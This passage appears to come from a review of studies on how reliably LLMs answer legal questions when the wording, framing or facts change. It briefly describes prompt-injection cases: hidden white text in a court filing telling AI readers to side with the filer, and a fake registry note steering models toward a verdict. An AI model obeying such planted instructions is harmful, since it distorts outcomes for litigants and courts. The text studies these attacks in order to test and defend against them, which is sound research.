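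The best evidence on the difference comes from outside law. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on three benchmarks. MMLU has 15,858 multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, SQuAD has questions about Wikipedia passages, and AMEGA has open-ended questions about medical cases. MMLU includes some law questions, but the researchers do not report results for them separately.

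They made two versions of each benchmark. For the "lexical" version, an LLM replaced words with synonyms throughout the text. For the syntactic version, software analyzed the grammar of each sentence and chose a suitable transformation, such as changing active to passive or "gave him the book" to "gave the book to him". An LLM then made the change, with instructions to preserve the meaning. The table shows the average loss across the 23 models.

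| Benchmark | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Synonyms hurt performance more than syntactic changes on all three benchmarks, and by far the most on MMLU. But the synonym version can change many words in every sentence, while the syntactic version makes at most one structural change to the main clause. The figures therefore compare two complete rewriting methods and do not show that changing one word matters more than changing one structure.

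Some synonyms also damaged the questions. In an example from the paper, the correct answer to a psychology question changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", even though the prompt included an instruction to preserve specialist terms. The first phrase is the established name of Abraham Maslow's theory, and a student who knew the theory well might hesitate over the second. Replacing "consideration" with "thoughtfulness" in a contract question causes the same problem. It is unknown how much of the 7.72 points comes from lost technical terms.

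Larger models lost more points on MMLU, which Kostić and colleagues describe as greater fragility, but they also started with higher accuracy. GPT-5-mini lost 9.3 points from a starting accuracy of 80.0%, and Llama 3.2 3B lost 7.0 points from 58.0%. Their performance drop ratios, the share of starting accuracy lost, are both about 12%.

The transformations change only the main clause, so even if these results carry over to law, they don't cover the center-embedded clauses that Martínez and colleagues found so harmful to people's recall of contracts. These studies don't show whether splitting up a sentence with such a clause would change an LLM's answer.

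### Appeals to sympathy

An edit can also make one side more likable without changing the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Both the judges and GPT-4o decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, based on a real one from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) credits the original design to Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn.

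The experiment used four versions of the case, varying how sympathetically the text portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. Law students had responded in much the same way, but judges had responded to sympathy and not to precedent. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by changing its prompt, without success.

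The result is more convincing because GPT-4o changed its decisions when the precedent changed. A model that always affirmed the lower court would have been unaffected by either sympathy or precedent. The comparison with human judges is weaker evidence because all four versions came from the same case and, if each judge decided one version, only about eight judges saw each.

It is also debatable whether ignoring sympathy is better. University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes a commentary suggesting that the judges' behavior could show either fallibility or wisdom. For a robustness test, the answer depends on the legal question the model is given. A defendant's remorse may properly affect a sentence, but it has no bearing on whether a trial court applied the right legal test.

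In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) found similar stability in eight newer models. Their main test covers decisions governed by explicit rules in healthcare, finance and education. In one, a lender must refuse an applicant whose credit score is 672 because the minimum is 680. The researchers added either a story of hardship or a neutral passage of about the same length. In a third version, they raised the score to 700, which should change the decision.

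The hardship stories had almost no effect. The researchers found a Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions, of 0.003. If about half of applicants would normally succeed, that is a difference of about 0.15 percentage points. Earlier studies of people in comparable settings found values from 0.3 to 0.8, and 0.3 would mean about 15 points. The models passed 82.2% of the checks in which the evidence changed, so they were not just repeating the same answer. In a small extension to immigration decisions, emotional stories moved approvals by 0.8 points, within the three-point limit the researchers had set in advance for a negligible effect.

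### Favorable framing and claims of authority

Other 2026 studies find much less stability when the added text favors one side of a dispute. *AFL-Law* (Malhotra and Dawar, 2026) first obtained a verdict on a neutral version of each of 100 cases from India's Supreme Court. It then added a legally irrelevant expert cue that supported one side, or framed the case in that side's favor, and counted how often the verdict changed.

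The expert cue changed 37% of verdicts from xAI's Grok 4-3 and 33% from Meta's Llama 4. Favorable framing changed 71% of verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at one level of reasoning effort and 76% at a higher level. It changed every verdict from another Grok model, Grok 4-20-R. These models are much newer than the 2023 and 2024 models in *J&H*, so the problem has persisted.

Malhotra and Dawar conclude that more reasoning made GPT-5.4 more sensitive to framing. But the difference is only five verdicts in 100 cases, which could be chance. There is stronger evidence that extra reasoning failed to solve the problem than that it made it worse. The 100% figure for Grok 4-20-R is also surprising, because some cases must have been clearer than others. It could mean that the model is extremely sensitive to framing, or that the framing changed the apparent facts as well as the tone.

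Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, report a lower but still substantial average flip rate of 28.6%. Their edits are meant to keep the facts the same while adding value-laden narration, changing which period the story presents, or making it more vivid. Simple changes to the prompt made the models more sensitive to framing. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models hard legal questions from real cases, along with arguments for both sides. The order of the parties and of the arguments also affected every model.

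These results do not necessarily contradict those of Chun and Elkins, because the tasks are very different. A sad story does not change whether a credit score is above 680, but appeals to a supreme court are often close, and a one-sided account can change the outcome of a close case without contradicting any rule. Emotional stories also differ from text that supports a particular verdict. Even in Chun and Elkins' tests, seven of the eight models yielded when the added text told them directly to approve the application.

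Kancelaria Skarbiec's *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing* (2026) describes a Connecticut litigant who hid tiny white text in his court filings, telling any AI model that read them to agree with him. The text had no effect because the judge had read a printed copy, but the court still withdrew the litigant's right to file electronically.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested five models on human rights cases, adding to the facts a fake registry note that contained an instruction to find a violation whatever the facts showed. The models found a violation in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases, but they would have done so in many of those cases without the note. Each model's verdicts with and without the note differed in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases. Rewording the question, with no fake note, changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, so some of the changes after the note may reflect general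 instability rather than obedience.

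## Rewording the question about a contract or statute

If a chatbot's answer about a contract depends on how the question is worded, two customers with identical policies can get opposite advice, and a lawyer can rephrase the question until the answer suits the client. Noam Kolt raised this problem early, in *Predicting Consumer Contracts* (2022), after finding that GPT-3's answers about websites' terms of service were highly sensitive to the wording of the questions. Judges have since begun to consult chatbots too.

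### Asking chatbots for ordinary meaning

US courts often interpret a disputed word as an ordinary speaker of American English would understand it. To find this ordinary meaning, judges use dictionaries, surveys, collections of everyday text and their own sense of the language. Federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom also consulted ChatGPT in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, which raised the question of whether a contractor who installed an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". According to Harvard Law School's report of a panel discussion, Newsom found no clear test in the dictionaries, so he and his law clerk tried a chatbot, at first mostly for amusement. He then reasoned that a model trained on millions of real texts might show how people normally use a word.

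Newsom did the same in *United States v. Deleon*, where the question was whether "physically restrained" describes threatening someone with a gun. In both cases he asked what the term ordinarily means. He told the panel that he would not want judges to ask a chatbot the question the court has to decide, such as whether a trampoline counts as landscaping. In most experiments, researchers ask that kind of deciding question because they can count yes-or-no answers, so the experiments test his practice only indirectly.

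In *Generative Interpretation*, the law professors Arbel and Hoffman (2024) used a series of disputes to argue for interpreting contracts with LLMs. As Purushothama and colleagues summarize it, part of the argument is that a model doesn't have to be perfectly accurate if it is harder to misuse than the alternatives. For example, a judge can already pick the dictionary that supports a preferred reading.

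Sensitivity to wording threatens this argument, because it would let a judge or a party pick the prompt instead. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues made subtle changes to Newsom's queries that led models to the opposite judgment. Their worst-case test used only two examples, so it shows that such wordings exist but not how common they are.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that even a model that always gave the same answer might not be measuring ordinary meaning. They also argue that no experiment could confirm that it was, because there is no accessible set of correct legal meanings to compare its answers with.

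### Two thousand paraphrases of five disputes

The law professor Jonathan Choi took five contract scenarios from Arbel and Hoffman's work and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each, instead of the 20 machine-generated paraphrases used before. Purushothama and colleagues explain that Choi's paraphrases reworded the whole scenario, including the question and the disputed term, some of them substantially. Choi then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two possible answers and concluded that models' legal judgments are "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model".

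Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, reply that Choi measured how widely the probabilities spread, but a court would want to know how often the verdict changes. They used Choi's published statistics to estimate this frequency for GPT-4.1. In two of the five scenarios, the verdict changed for at most 1.8% and 3.0% of the paraphrases, and in a third for 2–9%. In the other two, it changed for 28–52% and 31–47%, which is close to chance.

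Arbel and Hoffman are defending their own proposal here, and ranges derived from summary statistics are less reliable than a count of verdicts. Even so, their figures support part of Choi's case, because the answer depended heavily on the wording in two of the five disputes. Arbel and Hoffman note that all five come from the most contested questions in appellate litigation, where a model could reasonably be close to undecided. But a judge who asks once and gets a firm "yes" can't tell that another wording would have produced a firm "no". Even in the most stable scenario, 1.8% of the 2,000 paraphrases would be 36, enough for a determined party to find one.

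The result also depends on how the researcher measures the model's answer. Choi used two measures, one based on the probabilities of the answer tokens and one on confidence. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that, for the same scenario, the verdict changed for at least 28% of paraphrases on the token measure and at most 3.5% on the confidence measure. These figures can't both be good estimates of how often rewording would change the answer a user gets.

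Arbel and Hoffman also argue that people vary more than models do. In another part of Choi's research, people and models answered questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points from the average human answer, while the three models were 19.7 to 24.1 points away. GPT-4.1 was slightly closer to the average than a typical person was, and the other two models were no closer. More importantly, these figures compare different people with each other. They don't measure how often one person would change their answer if the question were reworded, which is the fair comparison for a reworded prompt.

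Their own experiment responds to the objection about missing correct answers. They hid a negotiated term from a real contract, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked people and models to predict what the term provided. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice as often as chance, and practicing lawyers were right 59% of the time. The models were right 88% of the time, and their answers stayed the same across different models and prompts. This is good evidence that models can be both accurate and stable on a legal task. But their accuracy fell from almost 100% when the hidden term was commercially normal to about 60% when it was unusual. Predicting what parties usually agree to is also a different task from interpreting a word, such as deciding whether "landscaping" includes a trampoline.

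### Nine ways to ask whether a policy covers a claim

Choi's paraphrases could change the scenario as well as the question. Purushothama and colleagues kept the policy and the facts fixed and varied only the question, using nine forms written by hand. They asked 15 models all nine forms for each of 138 insurance scenarios, which another research team had developed from 46 policy situations.

A scenario based on *Snell* illustrates the forms. John has insurance for claims that arise from his "landscaping" work. He installs an in-ground trampoline for the Smiths, whose daughter is later injured on it, and they successfully sue him. Each question begins by asking the model to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "landscaping". The table shortens the rest of each question. For each form, the last column gives the share of cases in which a model's answer differed from the one it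 gave to most of the nine forms, calculated from the study's counts across all models and scenarios.

| Form | Question | Reply that means "covered" | Against the model's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| No/yes | Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
| Negation | Is John not covered? | No | 24% |
| Agreement | Do you agree that John is covered? | Yes | 24% |
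| Agreement with negation | Do you agree that John is not covered? | No | 50% |
| Disagreement | Do you disagree that John is covered? | No | 61% |
| Disagreement with negation | Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Yes | 44% |
| Options | A: covered. B: not covered. | A | 39% |
| Options flipped | A: not covered. B: covered. | B | 24% |

The 15 models and 138 scenarios make 2,070 pairs, and the model gave the same verdict on all nine forms in only 9 of them. Seemingly trivial changes had large effects on some models. For example, adding "not" to the agreement question shifted the share of "covered" verdicts by 44 percentage points for Llama-70B, one of the larger models, and by 46 points for the version trained to follow instructions.

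The figure of 9 is so low that it is worth comparing with chance. If a model tossed a coin for each form, the probability of nine matching verdicts would be

2 × (1/2)<sup>9</sup> = 1/256,

or about 8 of the 2,070 pairs. By this measure the models as a group did no better than coins. But complete agreement is a severe standard, since one dissenting form out of nine is enough to fail it. The full distribution shows that the strongest model, GPT-4, was much more consistent than the group.

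| Forms that gave the majority verdict | Coin tosses | All 15 models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 49% | 31% | 3% |
| 6 of 9 | 33% | 34% | 7% |
| 7 of 9 | 14% | 27% | 41% |
| 8 of 9 | 4% | 7% | 46% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4% |

In 120 of the 138 scenarios, GPT-4's answers to one or two forms of the question conflicted with the verdict implied by most of its answers. If its errors had fallen at random across forms and scenarios, more scenarios would have had no conflicting answers, and more would have had three or four. This pattern suggests that GPT-4 misread the same one or two forms almost every time. The most likely candidate is the doubly negated form, "disagreement with negation", which shifted GPT-4's probabilities furthest from those for the plain question.

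The weakest models probably scored as inconsistent because they gave fixed replies. According to the table of forms, a model that replies "yes" to every question and "A" to every pair of options is in effect answering "covered" on five forms and "not covered" on four, the most inconsistent result possible. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model split five to four in 129 of the 138 scenarios and answered "covered" to every plain yes-or-no question, so it was probably ignoring both the policy and the question. Six of the 15 models gave the same answer to the plain question in at least 127 scenarios. Such models are useless for interpretation, but their splits don't show that rewording changed how they read the policy, because their answers apparently didn't depend on it.

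### Are the nine forms a fair test?

Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that people also find doubly negated questions hard. They included one to see how models handle convoluted but equivalent wording. Even the simple negation is awkward in everyday English. Many listeners would take "No" in reply to "Is John not covered?" to mean that John isn't covered, but the researchers count it as "covered".

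Nobody gave the nine forms to human participants, so it is unknown how consistently people would answer them. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) observe in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* that researchers have largely assumed, without testing, that only models are this sensitive to the wording of a prompt. A lawyer would probably always give the same answer whether asked for "yes or no" or "no or yes", but might well make a mistake when asked "do you disagree that John is not covered?"

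Four forms produced 67% of the dissenting answers: disagreement, the two that combine agreement or disagreement with negation, and the first version of the options. When the researchers set these aside, the remaining five still agreed completely in only 33% of cases. Five coin tosses would all match 6% of the time. Dropping the forms with the most dissent after seeing the results raises the score, so 33% is poor. However, this average includes models that always reply "yes" or "A", which would still contradict themselves on the remaining five forms and so could never agree completely. GPT-4 alone would probably have scored much higher.

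The study's biggest limitation as evidence about chatbots is its choice of models. Seven of the 15 had only been pretrained, so they continue text and have no training in answering questions. Seven more had received a limited amount of instruction training, and the largest of these had 70 billion parameters. The list also includes GPT-2, released in 2019. Purushothama and colleagues chose these models because Newsom's argument relies on the enormous amount of text that models learn from, and they wanted to test whether pretraining on that text is enough. Their results are strong evidence that it isn't, but much weaker evidence about today's leading models, which receive extensive further training and can reason before they answer.

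Two of the same researchers and Dawson Petersen have since tested a newer model. They collected new human answers to similar scenarios and used fewer question forms. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning switched on was relatively robust to rewording, but that its answers still differed from people's.

### Comparing the answers with people's

A model could give the same answer to every wording of the question and still misjudge what ordinary people understand. This can be checked for the insurance scenarios because more than 1,300 native English speakers in the US had answered them. (The paper gives both 1,338 and 1,346 as the total.) Most people thought the policy covered the claim in 84 scenarios and not in the other 54.

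The researchers compared the share of people who answered "covered" with the difference between the model's two probabilities:

Δ = *p*(covered) − *p*(not covered).

For example, if a model gives "covered" a probability of 0.6 and "not covered" 0.3, Δ is 0.3. They then fitted a straight line to predict the human share from Δ. *R*², which measures the fit, is 1 if the line accounts for all the variation in people's answers and 0 if it accounts for none. GPT-4 reached 0.60 with the plain yes-or-no question, and the instruction-trained Llama-70B reached 0.52. No other model exceeded 0.27, even with its best form of the question.

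The line correctly predicted the answer most people chose in 83% of scenarios for GPT-4 and 79% for Llama-70B. Always predicting "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. The 83% is a favorable estimate, because the researchers picked the best of nine forms and used the human answers to set the cutoff between "covered" and "not covered". The models may also have seen some of the scenarios in training, since the dataset dates from 2023.

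Purushothama and colleagues argue that a tool that is wrong about one time in six defeats its purpose. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Eric Martínez takes a more favorable view of similar numbers. He tested models on real US cases about ordinary or plain meaning, and GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. He found that models predict this consensus about as well as judges who use dictionaries and the traditional rules of interpretation. If so, the choice between a model and a judge's usual tools depends not only on average accuracy but also on whether the parties can see and challenge how the answer was reached, and on how easily someone could have steered it.

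Some of GPT-4's apparent mistakes may be an effect of the researchers' own wording, because they asked the model and the human participants different questions. In one scenario, Belinda's policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures, and the tub cracks and leaks through the floor. GPT-4 strongly favored "covered", but only 17% of people agreed. The participants were asked only whether the policy covered the claim, and they could reply "can't decide". The prompt told GPT-4 to consider only how people would understand "internal source". A bathtub inside the house fits that phrase, even though paint isn't water, so GPT-4 may have answered this narrower question correctly.

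### When the scoring creates the instability

A study can also exaggerate sensitivity to wording if it misreads the replies. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of the sensitivity reported outside law. Many studies compare the probabilities of the permitted options, such as the letters A to D, and ignore what the model would write. Others search the reply for an exact string. A model that answers correctly in an unexpected format then counts as wrong, and a reworded instruction can change the format without changing the answer.

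Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six general benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. They scored the replies with the usual methods and then with another LLM, which compared each reply with the correct answer. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the usual scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the LLM as scorer, the standard deviation was half a point. The two methods gave similar results where the original scoring was already careful, as on a set of mathematics problems.

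Individual answers were less stable than accuracy. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions of the instructions. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right every time or wrong every time. On the other 27%, whether it was right depended on the version. That share was 48% for a difficult set of science questions. These results are more reassuring for someone comparing models than for someone with a single question about an insurance policy.

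The criticism applies to the nine-form study in principle, because Purushothama and colleagues used the probability of the first token. To check this method, they read all 1,242 replies from the pretrained Llama-70B. The method matched a human reading in 1,217 of them, or 98%, and was clearly wrong in 10, so scoring can't explain that model's inconsistency. The check doesn't rule out scoring as the cause for the instruction-trained models, which are more likely to begin with an explanation. Arbel and Hoffman cite research on such models in which the first token and the written answer disagreed more than 60% of the time.

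Hua and colleagues also varied the wording less than Purushothama and colleagues did. The 12 versions Hua and colleagues used changed the instructions and the answer format but never turned a question into its opposite, so their results can't show whether a model handles "not covered" correctly.

Reversed questions can also cause scoring errors. The benchmark *JudgeSense* tests whether LLMs that grade other models' output return the same verdict under two wordings of the instruction. In the first version, by Bellibatlu (2026), one wording of the questions about factual accuracy reversed the other, so a consistent model had to answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. The scoring counted these answers as a disagreement, which put the models' agreement with themselves at only about 63% on these questions. Correcting the mistake raised it to about 90%.

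Purushothama and colleagues avoided this mistake by converting every reply into "covered" or "not covered" before comparing them. The conversion assumes that the model took account of the word "not". If the model ignored the word and replied "yes" to mean that John was covered, the conversion records "not covered". This seems to have happened sometimes. On some negated forms, the instruction-trained Llama-70B's converted answers moved in the opposite direction from people's, as they would if it had ignored the negation. A person who relied on such a reply would still be misled. Asking a plain question would avoid this error, but it would not make a model trustworthy if its interpretation of the policy changed with each new wording.

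Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) rebuilt *JudgeSense* after the first version was withdrawn. The new version measures how much models' answers still vary with wording when neither wording reverses the question and the replies are easy to read. For example, one instruction asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and another asks whether it is "accurate". Across 25 models, such changes lowered agreement on factual questions by an average of 5.7 percentage points, after subtracting each model's disagreement with itself on identical prompts. When the models were asked for a rating from 1 to 5, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points. None of the questions concern law, but a chatbot will probably be less consistent when asked to rate the strength of a claim from 1 to 5 than when asked whether the policy covers it.

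The researchers also raise a question about Hua and colleagues' solution. If an LLM scores the replies, its own verdicts may depend on how the researcher words the scoring instructions.

### Questions from people without lawyers

People are far more likely to describe their problem in everyday language, perhaps in distress, than to ask whether someone disagrees that a claim is not covered. A lawyer might write that "the tenant gave 30 days' written notice of termination", while the tenant might write "I sent them a letter a month ago saying I'm leaving and now they're keeping my deposit!!"

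*Beyond Expert Benchmarks*, a 2026 study, tested this kind of difference on three frontier models. The researchers took questions from LegalBench and rewrote the description of the situation in calm lay language, then rewrote the calm version to sound distressed. They kept the original question templates and scoring, so the edits changed only the account of the facts. One model was almost completely robust. The least robust model performed significantly and steadily worse as the wording went from expert to calm to distressed. The effect also varied with the area of law.

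One frontier model was almost unaffected by changes in phrasing, so this sensitivity isn't inevitable, and a result from one leading model can't safely be assumed to hold for another. The errors followed four patterns. Distressed wording sometimes improved an answer because the added emphasis made the situation clearer. Some of the losses could still come from the rewriting itself, since "a letter a month ago" is less precise than "30 days' written notice".

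*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* explains why this matters for people who can't afford a lawyer. Most legal benchmarks use facts that an expert has selected and organized, so they measure the best a model can do. People who represent themselves may leave out facts, hide the important ones in a long story or start from a popular misconception about the law. The paper presents its small test as a starting point for discussion, not firm evidence. The test also counts only correct answers, so it doesn't distinguish a model that declines to answer from one that is confidently wrong, though declining is safer for someone without a lawyer.

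Irrelevant remarks can change a model's answer even when the question is clear. Harvard Law School describes research by Carissa Chen, who sent more than 800,000 queries to 16 commercial models from the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude families, using 100 questions of interpretation from past disputes. In one example, telling a model that red is the best color in the world influenced its answer about whether a tomato is a vegetable. Answers also changed over a period of months even when the questions were identical. Harvard Law School's account supports the claim that these effects occur across major commercial models, but it doesn't give their rates.

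The panel disagreed about whether Newsom's more general questions would avoid the problem. His former clerk Alana Frederick thought models could predict ordinary usage well if they learned from experiments on how people understand language. Joel Erickson, who helped design Chen's experiment, expected a general question about "landscaping" to produce the same inconsistency as a question about the trampoline. A judge who asks a general question must also apply the definition it gets back, so a small change in the chatbot's wording could change the outcome of a close case without a visible change from "yes" to "no".

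Chen suggests using the instability as a diagnostic. If many models give the same answer under many wordings, as they do when asked whether a car is a vehicle, the ordinary meaning may be clear. If their answers diverge, the judge has reason to doubt that it is. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models trained on similar text can share the same mistake. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study of nine leading models used as graders, whose errors overlapped so much that together they provided only about as much independent information as two.

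## Edits that should change the answer

A model that always answers "covered" passes any test that only checks whether its answer stays the same after a neutral edit, so a tester has to pair each neutral edit with one that changes the correct answer.

Take the clause on accessories in Steve's car policy, and the navigation unit that broke inside his car.

| Wording of the policy | Correct answer | Model that always answers "covered" | Model that changes its answer after any edit |
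|---|---|---|---|
| "while in or on the car" (original) | Covered | Right | Right |
| "while on or in the car" | Covered | Right | Wrong |
| "while on the outside of the car" | Not covered | Wrong | Right |

Neither model bases its answers on what the policy covers, but a test with only one kind of edit would give one of them full marks.

### Finding planted flaws in contracts

In *Better Call CLAUSE*, researchers at Arizona State University planted flaws in contracts and asked LLMs to find them. They started with CUAD, which has about 510 commercial contracts, and ContractNLI, which has about 607, mostly nondisclosure agreements. From these they made 7,514 edited contracts containing 23,955 flaws, so the same originals appear many times with different edits.

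There are ten kinds of flaw, because each of five basic kinds can conflict either with another part of the contract or with the law. The table gives the share of flaws that the models failed to locate in the CUAD contracts, as a range across the four models tested.

| Flaw | What the edit does | Missed: conflict within the contract | Missed: conflict with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Makes a clear duty or definition vague | 49–72% | 50–90% |
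| Inconsistency | Sets a deadline, duty or penalty that conflicts with another | 55–73% | 59–81% |
| Misaligned terminology | Uses a term in a way that doesn't fit its definition | 55–80% | 42–77% |
| Omission | Removes necessary information | 59–81% | 64–87% |
| Structural flaw | Puts a clause in a misleading place or breaks a cross-reference | 43–68% | 44–71% |

All four models missed omissions more often than any other type of conflict within the contract, plausibly because a missing term leaves no suspicious wording in the text.

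Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the flaws. Its prompts gave it a role, such as senior compliance officer, along with definitions and examples. When the flaw was a conflict with the law, it also had to name the law and supply two web addresses. Gemini 2.5 Flash then assessed each edit, using the text of the law where the software could retrieve it. The researchers kept only the edits it classed as strong contradictions, and they instructed it to reject any contradiction that was subtle or took legal expertise to identify. The researchers say they want to test whether models catch subtle flaws, but this filter removes many of them.

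The same two Gemini models were also tested, along with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. All four date from 2024 or 2025 and are far weaker than today's leading models. In the simplest task, they answered "yes" or "no" to whether a contract contained any discrepancy. The table shows the results on CUAD contracts for ambiguities that conflict with the law. The share of unedited contracts flagged is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

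| Model | Edited contracts flagged | Unedited contracts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 82% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% | 74% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 95% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 88% | 40.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest F1 score, 63.7, and the researchers rank it first for that reason, but a program that answered "yes" every time would score about 66. Edited contracts made up about half of the CUAD test and only about a third of the ContractNLI test. That difference alone would lower the always-"yes" program's score to about 50, so the lower F1 scores on ContractNLI don't by themselves support the researchers' conclusion that it is harder.

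Some of the false alarms may be correct, since real contracts contain mistakes and the researchers do not report checking the originals for them. Such mistakes can't explain why GPT-4o-mini flagged far more originals than edited copies, because most mistakes in an original would also be in its copies. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so accuracy of 33% suggests that the two sets of contracts differed in some other way or that the scoring contained an error.

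The models also had to explain the flaws they found. Two LLMs graded the explanations from 0 to 5, and average scores were 3.5 to 4.4 for clarity but only 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. Scores varied widely with the kind of flaw. On ContractNLI, GPT-4o rated the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash's explanations at 4.2 for ambiguities that conflicted with the law and 1.5 for omissions that conflicted with another clause.

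When a flaw conflicted with the law, the best model named the expected law less than 14% of the time. The expected law was the one Gemini 2.0 Flash cited when it wrote the flaw, so a model that cited a different but equally relevant law would have been marked wrong.

### How realistic are the flaws?

A legal expert confirmed that the categories of flaw were relevant to real contracts. Three researchers in language processing, not law, then reviewed 13,275 edits and accepted 98.58% of them as meaningful contradictions. The paper describes the reviewed edits as 25% of the dataset, but they would be 55% of the 23,955 edits. The 25% may refer to the edits before filtering.

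The reviewers agreed closely: their lowest Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.97. If each accepted about 98.6% of the 13,275 edits, two reviewers with that score would have disagreed on about 11. The reviewers saw the model's explanation of each supposed contradiction, which may have encouraged them to accept the edit.

The printed examples are less convincing than the validation figures. One comes from a drug promotion agreement that defines a "Detail" as a face-to-face sales presentation and excludes presentations at conventions. The edit changes the definition to include them. According to the dataset, this contradicts a clause that requires the company to keep records of every Detail. But the two clauses are compatible, because the company can record its convention presentations too. The justification in the dataset compares the new definition with the old one,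 which is no longer in the contract.

Another edit changes an endorsement contract so that a company only "should aim to obtain" a celebrity's approval for its advertisements, instead of needing written approval. The dataset records this as a conflict with the federal law on false endorsement. That law concerns uses likely to mislead people about who endorses a product, so weakening the contract's approval clause doesn't break it.

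The prompt for writing flaws also conflicts with the reviewers' guidelines. The prompt includes an example in which a duty to comply with zoning laws becomes a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to comply. The guidelines use almost the same change, to a clause on employment law, as an example of an edit to reject.

Real drafting errors can be much smaller. The paper lists a contract that gave a party "fifteen (30)" days to correct a breach and a casino construction contract whose missing waiver of consequential damages led to a $14.5 million award.

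The edit to "Detail" changes the parties' duties without creating a clear contradiction. A tester could ask a model whether a convention presentation counts as a Detail. The correct answer is "no" under the original contract and "yes" under the edited one, and the model would not need to find anything wrong with either.

### Changing the facts of a criminal case

*Which Changes Matter?*, by Chen, Cai and colleagues, directly tests edits that should change the answer, including changes to facts that separate similar crimes, such as theft and fraud. It also tests edits that should not change the answer, which partly follow *J&H* and include misleading instructions.

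The should-change test uses 8,000 pairs of short Chinese criminal cases, built from templates for crimes such as bribery and drug dealing. The cases average 135 Chinese characters. The model must name every article of the criminal law that applies, an average of 1.65 per case. In one pair, the edited version of a bribery case adds an intermediary, a benefit and the defendant's surrender to the authorities. The correct answer then also includes article 67, on surrender and confession.

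The researchers tested GPT-5.2 on its own and as part of LexGuard, their system for reducing the influence of irrelevant text. GPT-5.2 is much newer than the models in *Better Call CLAUSE*, though OpenAI has since released stronger models.

LexGuard first uses an LLM to turn each statute into formal conditions:

ArticleGuard ∧ ClauseGuard ⇒ Penalty.

The article guard checks whether the case falls within the general scope of the article. The clause guard checks the details, including intent, harm, amounts and exceptions. If both are satisfied, the penalty range for that clause applies. For drug dealing under article 347, the simplified conditions for methamphetamine are:

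| Amount and circumstances | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Large amount or severe circumstances | 15 years, life or death |
| 10 to 50 grams | At least 7 years |
| Under 10 grams, serious circumstances | 3 to 7 years |
| Under 10 grams, no serious circumstances | Up to 3 years |

Next, one LLM agent reads the case as a prosecutor and another as a defense lawyer. Each extracts facts and proposes articles. The logic solver Z3 then checks which articles' conditions the facts satisfy. In the researchers' example, a defendant named Gong sold 2 grams of methamphetamine, so the lowest sentencing range applies. Changing 2 grams to 20 would raise the sentence to at least seven years. Changing Gong's education would have no effect as long as the agents extracted the same legal facts, because none of the conditions mentions education.

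The solver can't check whether the extracted facts are true. In the case description, Gong had been through administrative detention and compulsory drug treatment, and he confessed after his arrest. But both agents reported earlier convictions and a voluntary surrender. The system then recorded a previous prison sentence and applied article 65, which imposes a heavier punishment on repeat offenders. The researchers use this case to illustrate how LexGuard works, although they acknowledge that extraction errors can spread through the system.

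Translating a statute into logic also means choosing one reading of it. A system like this could apply the wrong reading of the list in *Pulsifer* every time. The researchers acknowledge that LexGuard can't fully represent deliberately ambiguous provisions.

### The results and how the researchers scored them

The table compares LexGuard with three ways of using GPT-5.2 directly. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which the researchers added misleading text such as fabricated authorities or instructions to reach a certain verdict.

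| Method | Should change: overall score | Should change: alignment | Should change: exact match | Misleading text: same answer | Misleading text: right before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.7235 | 0.7434 | 0.6911 | 0.0573 | 0.0082 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 0.7341 | 0.7503 | 0.7076 | 0.0401 | 0.0100 |
| Prompt with examples | 0.7360 | 0.7359 | 0.7361 | 0.0735 | 0.0238 |
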